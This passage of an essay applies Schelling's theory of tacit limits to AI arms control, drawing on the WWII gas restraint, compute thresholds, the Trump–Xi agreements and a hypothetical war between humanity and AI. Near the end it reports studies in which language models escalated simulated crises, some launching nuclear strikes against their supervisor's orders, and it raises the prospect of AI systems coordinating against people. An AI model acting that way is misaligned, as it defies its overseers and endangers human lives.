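This pattern fits Schelling's argument. The rules on submarines and bombing were limits of degree, since they allowed some sinkings and some bombs, and both collapsed. Legro, however, held that governments recognized a distinct limit in all three cases, so on his reading the gas rule did not stand out for clarity, and clarity did not predict restraint. Legal standing did not predict it either. The submarine rule collapsed first, although the major powers had written it into a treaty in 1930 and reaffirmed it in 1936.

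A rule that is clear on paper can still leave room for excuses at sea. On 3 September 1939 a German submarine sank the British liner *Athenia*, killing 112 people. The submarine's captain, Joseph Lemp, said he had taken the liner for an armed cruiser because it was zigzagging without lights, though it was neither zigzagging nor unlit. Later that month a German naval staff officer suggested letting submarines sink darkened ships, as long as the captains wrote in their logs that they had mistaken them for warships. An officer who had fired mustard gas could not so easily claim that he had mistaken it for high explosive.

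Schelling's theory has more trouble explaining why two sides behaved differently under a rule that was equally conspicuous to both. In December 1939 the British submarine *Salmon* sighted the German liner *Bremen* and surfaced to order it to stop, as the law normally required, but a German aircraft drove the submarine away. The *Bremen* was carrying troops, so the *Salmon* could lawfully have torpedoed it. Legro attributes the difference to organizational culture, a military service's settled beliefs about how wars should be fought. German submariners trained to attack merchant shipping, whereas the Royal Navy thought submarines should be used against warships and looked down on them as the weapon of weaker powers.

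Legro notes that for most of the interwar period the Royal Navy expected to fight Japan, which was very vulnerable to attacks on its shipping, yet did not seriously consider using submarines to attack that shipping. This is his reply to the objection that Britain depended on seaborne trade and so had good reason to protect the rule whatever its navy believed.

Legro makes a similar argument about bombing. On the night of 11–12 May 1940 British aircraft bombed Mönchengladbach, possibly without authority, and from 15 May bombing Germany was British policy. Germany did not retaliate against Britain then, and Hitler reportedly put the early raids down to someone losing his head. On 24 August twelve German bombers missed their targets and hit London, killing four people. Churchill called for retaliation the next day, and about 100 bombers set off for Berlin. He had been asking since July whether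 the air force could be ready to bomb Berlin by 1 September, so the London raid may have given him an opportunity more than it provoked him. Legro's explanation is that the Royal Air Force had spent twenty years arguing that bombing would break an enemy's morale, while the German air force existed mainly to support the army.

This comparison is weaker than it looks because the raids crossed different lines: the British bombed the German homeland, while the Germans bombed a capital city. A capital stands out more than the Ruhr, so Schelling might have expected a stronger reaction to a raid on London. The German air force was also busy in France in May. Still, we could not infer from salience alone that Churchill was already looking for a way to cross the line.

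Legro finds that both the British and German armed forces had a culture of dislike for gas. British officers remembered the civilian chemists and special gas companies of the First World War as a nuisance, and the air force did not want gas to take up space in its bombers. In Germany, gas did not fit the army's belief in fast manoeuvre. This dislike would explain why commanders in both countries hushed up incidents that they might have used as a pretext for using gas.

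Legro compared his explanation, the culture of each armed service, with three rivals across seven cases from the three kinds of warfare. The rivals were the general confusion of war, the fear of being struck first, and the supposed tendency of all armed forces to favour escalation. Culture matched the outcome in all seven cases, and no rival matched more than three. The comparison did not include focal points, so it does not test Schelling's explanation. Legro also had to judge each service's culture himself, already knowing the outcomes.

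The two theories are compatible. Schelling's may explain why "no gas" was the rule the two sides could settle on, and Legro's may explain why each government's advisers saw so little to gain by breaking it.

### Germany in 1945

Germany became more careful to avoid gas warfare in 1945, although the model of repeated dealings implies that a country with so little future left to protect should have turned to gas. Germany was also on the defensive, where gas is most useful, and had nerve agents that the Allies lacked. Early in the year the high command ordered chemical stocks moved out of the path of the advancing Allies and gave them priority on scarce transport, so that no accident could provide a pretext for gas attacks. After a depot accident in April contaminated the land for twenty kilometres around, the military recommended telling the Allies where the remaining stocks were, but Hitler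 refused.

Retaliation could still make things worse, even for a country in ruins. The Allies controlled the air and could have gassed German cities almost at will, while Germany had few aircraft left to retaliate with. The model also treats Germany as a single player, although the regime was doomed and many of its officers expected to outlive it and answer to the victors. Legro mentions one historian's suggestion that Hitler may have ordered gas attacks at the end of the war and that his subordinates did not carry them out. The evidence is thin, but restraint by his subordinates would explain what the model gets wrong better than any supposed scruple on Hitler's part.

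### What counts as gas

Since 1945 the main disputes have been about what counts as "gas". American forces in Vietnam used large quantities of CS, a tear gas, sometimes to drive people out of tunnels and bunkers before attacking them with other weapons. The US government argued that the Geneva Protocol, which it had still not ratified, did not cover riot-control agents, partly on the grounds that tear gas was more humane than the alternatives. Senator David Reed had made a similar argument about gas in general when he opposed ratification in the 1920s, complaining that the ban would oblige American troops to blow up enemies they could have blinded for an hour.

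In 1969 the United Nations General Assembly voted 80 to 3, with 36 abstentions, for a resolution interpreting the Protocol as covering all toxic chemical agents in international conflicts. Britain nevertheless decided in 1970 that the Protocol did not cover CS. The United States ratified the Protocol in 1975 and gave up first use of riot-control agents in war, except for defensive purposes such as rescuing downed pilots.

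The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, forbids riot-control agents "as a method of warfare" but allows the police to use them, so whether a grenade containing them is legal depends on how it is used. Schelling thought enemies could hardly agree on this kind of limit without talking, and diplomats needed years of open negotiation to agree on the convention.

The war in Ukraine has strained this part of the rule. In May 2024 the United States accused Russia of using riot-control agents in combat, along with chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War. Russia denied it. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which oversees the convention, reported in November 2024 and February 2025 that samples from near the front line contained the riot-control agent CS, but did not say who had used it. In July 2025 Dutch and German intelligence services said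 that Russian use had become widespread and included chloropicrin. They did not report mustard gas or nerve agents, so the reported breaches had so far stayed close to the boundary of the rule. Ukraine, like Ethiopia and China before it, had no chemical weapons to retaliate with.

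## The example applied to AI weapons and capabilities

Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) use "no gas" as a standard of clarity. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, cite it as the kind of rule that works, because each state knows what the others expect of it. To explore which military uses of AI states might restrain, they draw on earlier attempts at arms control, from the medieval ban on crossbows to the treaties on landmines.

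In their scheme, success depends on desirability and feasibility. Desirability is a weapon's military value weighed against its perceived horribleness, which covers cruel injuries, harm to civilians and threats to stability. Feasibility depends on how clear the limit is, whether states can comply with it and verify that others do, and how many states have to join.

Scharre and Lamberth think military value matters most to whether a limit on a weapon holds. Nuclear weapons are more horrible than chemical ones, but states have found them too useful to give up. The ban on permanently blinding lasers has held partly because armies lose little by obeying it, since they may still use lasers that dazzle an enemy temporarily.

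On clarity, they find that complete bans have mostly held, while rules that allowed some uses of bombers and submarines failed. They note some cases that don't fit this pattern. The landmine and cluster munition treaties look absolute, but their definitions contain complicated exceptions. The Cold War missile treaties also had complicated rules, but they needed only two parties and applied in peacetime.

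This record supports simple rules less strongly than it appears to. Armies could do without most of the weapons that states banned outright, such as exploding bullets, so low military value may explain much of the success that Scharre and Lamberth credit to clarity. The bombing case is also doubtful. In *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, they trace the collapse of restraint to the accidental German raid on London in August 1940, but bombing Germany had been British policy since May.

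Scharre and Lamberth think a ban on all military AI is unachievable. People disagree about what counts as AI, and giving up military AI would be like pledging "no industrialization" in the late nineteenth century. States of that period did agree to limit particular products of industry, and Scharre and Lamberth expect that limits on AI would also have to name particular uses.

Verification would still be hard. A "smart" missile can look just like a "dumb" one, and a state could change the software once inspectors had left. States could instead limit something visible. If they feared swarms of small drones hunting people, for example, they could ban all small armed drones, whatever software they ran. Both sides would lose some weapons that neither objected to, which is the kind of inconvenience Schelling thought enemies might have to accept.

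### Current proposals

Several writers on AI cite Schelling, but none of those discussed here tests the current proposals against his criteria. The verdicts in this table are inferences from his argument.

| Proposed limit | All-or-none? | Would both sides recognize the line? | Would a breach be seen? | Could it be answered in kind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No weapons that attack people without human control | In form, but control comes in degrees | Only roughly | Seldom | Yes |
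| Human control over nuclear use | Yes for the launch order, no for warning and advice | Mostly | Hardly ever | Yes, but at great risk to the side that did so |
| Thresholds of training computation | No | Yes, once they agree on a number | Perhaps, if governments track chips | Yes |
| No self-replication or self-improvement | Nearly for replication, no for improvement | Unclear | Not reliably | Yes, but it would add to the danger |

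A ban on weapons that select and attack people without human control is less clear than "no gas" because the word "control" is vague. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026) summarizes a Guardian article which said, citing investigative reports, that the US military is aiming for 1,000 AI-assisted targeting decisions an hour. One officer approving them all would have 3.6 seconds for each, and ten officers dividing the work would have 36. It is hard to say how fast approvals can get before humans are no longer in control. An army accused of letting machines choose could always reply that somebody had approved the target. A German staff officer wanted a similar excuse in 1939, when he proposed that submarine captains log darkened ships as warships.

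In November 2026 the 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva to decide whether to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons, as seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had proposed. Midway through the conference, 98 states backed a binding agreement, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. But the convention works by consensus, and Russia objected. The parties agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) adds that the resulting rules could be binding or optional.

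China was willing to accept a new protocol, while the United States was reluctant to be bound by one. These governments could talk freely, whereas Schelling wrote about the difficulty of agreeing on limits without communicating. Some of the states best able to build the weapons want to remain free to do so, which in Scharre and Lamberth's terms is a problem of desirability.

A simpler limit is the one Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to in November 2024, that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, cites Schelling on cooperation between adversaries when he discusses this agreement, and notes that Britain and France have made similar commitments.

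Whether a human gives the launch order is close to a yes-or-no question, but the agreement leaves open how much that human may rely on a machine. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a computer's warning of an American attack was false. Horowitz worries that a future officer might trust an AI system too much to recognize a false warning.

Scharre and Lamberth point out that an adversary probably could not observe a breach. The limit may hold anyway, because each government has its own reasons not to let a machine start a nuclear war. Horowitz expects states to take fewer risks with AI the more confident they are that their nuclear forces would survive a first strike. If he is right, secure missiles and submarines may do more to keep humans in control than the agreement does.

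When Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, they agreed that humans must stay in control of military AI, which extended beyond nuclear weapons. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the result by saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes" and that SI should not be autonomous "for major military actions" (Faisal 2026, *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*). "SI", for superintelligence, is the administration's preferred term for advanced AI.

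Those are two different rules. The first would forbid a machine to decide by itself to shoot down a single drone, while the second would seem to allow it. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the agreement will work. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that the two sides agreed in September to set up a channel on AI safety, so they may be able to ask each other. In a war, the word "major" would cause the trouble that Schelling expected from "some gas".

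Some laws set capability thresholds by the amount of computation used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. California's SB 53, signed in 2025, sets its threshold at 10²⁶. Neither law forbids larger models, but both place extra duties on their developers, such as publishing how they manage risks.

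These are limits of degree, though a power of ten stands out more than a number like 3.7 × 10²⁵. Round numbers narrow the choice but don't settle it, as the two legislatures showed by picking different ones. As training methods improve, developers can also build more capable systems while staying under a fixed threshold. If the computation needed for a given ability halved every year, what takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²⁵ in about 3.3 years, and a developer could reach the same ability without crossing the lower threshold.

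Other proposals would draw red lines at particular abilities. Chinese and Western scientists who met in Beijing in March 2024 proposed that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. A public appeal in September 2025 asked governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026.

A limit on self-replication is more like "no gas" than a limit on self-improvement is, because a system either has copied itself to another machine or has not. But the proposal concerns what a system is able to do, and testers measure that as a success rate, anywhere from 0 to 100 per cent. Self-improvement is even harder to define, because AI systems already help people build better AI systems, so the rule would have to specify how much help is too much.

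In Shenzhen, Trump and Xi agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI. They also discussed superintelligence without specifically defining it, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). They would need a definition before they could agree on a limit on superintelligence.

### How AI differs from gas

Scharre and Lamberth argue that states could restrict particular AI weapons, or particular ways of using them, as the early arms treaties did for other weapons without trying to restrict chemistry or the internal combustion engine. Giving up all military AI would go further than giving up gas, which a country could do while keeping its chemical industry, because an army would also lose software for tasks such as maintaining its trucks.

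AI ability also grows by degrees. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein describes research showing that language models improve predictably with more data and computation, but that some abilities appear suddenly. A sudden jump could be a natural place for a limit, but only if people expected it.

Gas and nuclear weapons also vary in degree, but tradition set each apart from other weapons. AI has no such tradition yet, and the more routinely armies use AI, the harder it will be to establish one.

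The most serious difference is that proposals about AI capabilities restrict development, whereas "no gas" restricted only use in war and allowed stockpiling. Soldiers would usually know if they were attacked with gas, but a government could secretly train a forbidden model for months.

The model of repeated dealings shows how much this delay matters. Suppose that a breach goes unnoticed for n periods, during which the cheating side gets f each time, and that retaliation brings w ever after. Restraint then pays when

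dⁿ ≥ (f − r)/(f − w).

With the earlier values of f = 5, r = 3 and w = 0, the threshold for d rises from 0.4 to 0.74 if the other side takes three periods to notice, and to 0.83 if it takes five. A secret lead might also leave the cheating side better off after discovery. If that increased w to 2, a three-period delay would raise the threshold to about 0.87.

One advantage of limits on development is that governments can negotiate them in peacetime. Trump and Xi met three times in 2026, and their officials could work out a complicated rule if both governments wanted one, as American and Soviet negotiators did for missiles. Schelling's argument for simple rules applies better to limits that have to hold during a war, such as a ban on letting machines choose human targets.

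### Whether to attempt arms control

Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* that AI treaties would restrain only the side that obeys its own laws. They expect China to cheat while American courts hold American companies to the rules. They also think China is behind in the most advanced models and chips, so it would gain from slowing everyone down. They cite German violations of the Versailles Treaty and Soviet violations of nuclear agreements as precedents.

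They consider verification almost impossible because the same model can write both a legal brief and a phishing campaign, and inspectors would have nothing to count. (Anthropic's model Claude largely wrote the section containing this argument, and Dodge and Hochberg edited it.) Instead of a treaty, they want the United States to deny China advanced chips and chip-making tools and to develop AI as fast as possible.

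Their objection is strong against a ban on secret development, where the delay in the formula above could be long, but weaker against limits on visible use. The Geneva Protocol had no inspectors, and Britain could threaten retaliation without trusting Germany.

Their alternative also depends on some of the verification they dismiss. They say computing power cannot be inspected or capped, but export controls work only if somebody can find out where the chips go. They admit current enforcement is imperfect, citing a case in Singapore in which prosecutors charged three men with fraud over the destination of servers containing restricted chips. If governments could track chips well enough to enforce an embargo, they would have part of what they need to verify a limit on computation.

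Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, agree that nobody can yet verify a treaty on military AI and concede that the time for one may not have come. But they want researchers to start work on verification tools now. They give an example from the Cold War, when a treaty banned one Soviet missile but not another that looked the same from outside, and experts built a detector that told the two apart by their neutrons. AI has no equivalent, and Fujimoto and Benz propose studying whether limits on computing power could serve that purpose for military systems.

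Preparation carries less risk than a bad treaty and doesn't require trusting anyone, but it may take a long time. Scharre and Lamberth list 17 years between 1874 and 1938 in which the leading military powers met to discuss arms control, and some of their agreements still failed in wartime.

### Limits in a war with AI systems

Goldstein applies Schelling's example to a conflict between humanity and AI systems that have their own goals, can reason strategically and are about as powerful as people. He asks whether the two sides could keep such a war limited, and represents the choice with these payoffs, where the row player's payoff is listed first.

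| | Other side fights total war | Other side fights limited war |
|---|---|---|
| **Total war** | 0.1, 0.1 | 0.3, 0 |
| **Limited war** | 0, 0.3 | 0.4, 0.4 |

Each side does best if both hold back and worst if it holds back alone. If p is the chance that the other side fights a limited war, restraint is worth 0.4p and total war is worth 0.1 + 0.2p, so restraint is better only when p is above one half. Focal points help people reach that level of confidence, and Goldstein thinks many of them would be missing.

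Human enemies can spare each other's civilians and cities because both sides have them. AI systems might have no cities, and no civilians either, since any of them might be able to fight. They might hold no territory with a border where fighting could stop, and the data centres they run on may be in human cities. Familiar distinctions between weapons might also mean little to them.

Goldstein treats this as a failure to coordinate, but much of the problem is how to keep a limit. A focal point doesn't have to burden both sides equally, as Schelling's parachutist example shows, and an AI system trained on human writing could well recognize "no gas" as an obvious rule. But gas doesn't harm computers, so an AI system could use it without fearing gas in return, as Italy could in Ethiopia. People would have to threaten a different response, one that both sides saw as fitting.

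Some of Goldstein's remedies would create such answers. He suggests giving AI systems a territory of their own, separating civilian from military systems, and publishing "price lists" that match each human city to a computing cluster. He adapts the last idea from a proposal the physicist Leo Szilard made for nuclear war.

Experiments offer only indirect evidence on whether AI systems would respect human limits. Fujimoto and Benz describe a 2024 study in which five language models played national leaders in simulated crises. All five escalated, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear action. In a 2025 study of 12 newer models, some launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders. The models could presumably identify nuclear weapons as something people regard as different, but that did not guarantee that they would respect the limit. Both studies used models that are now old,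 and a simulation has no real consequences.

Ballestero and colleagues tested coordination more directly by giving their matching tasks to both people and language models. The models tended to give similar answers even without a reward for matching, and coordinated very well with one. But agreement among models does not show that a model and a person would settle on the same limit. It could even make a conflict more dangerous by helping AI systems act together against people. Goldstein suggests building AI systems with varied designs to make this harder.
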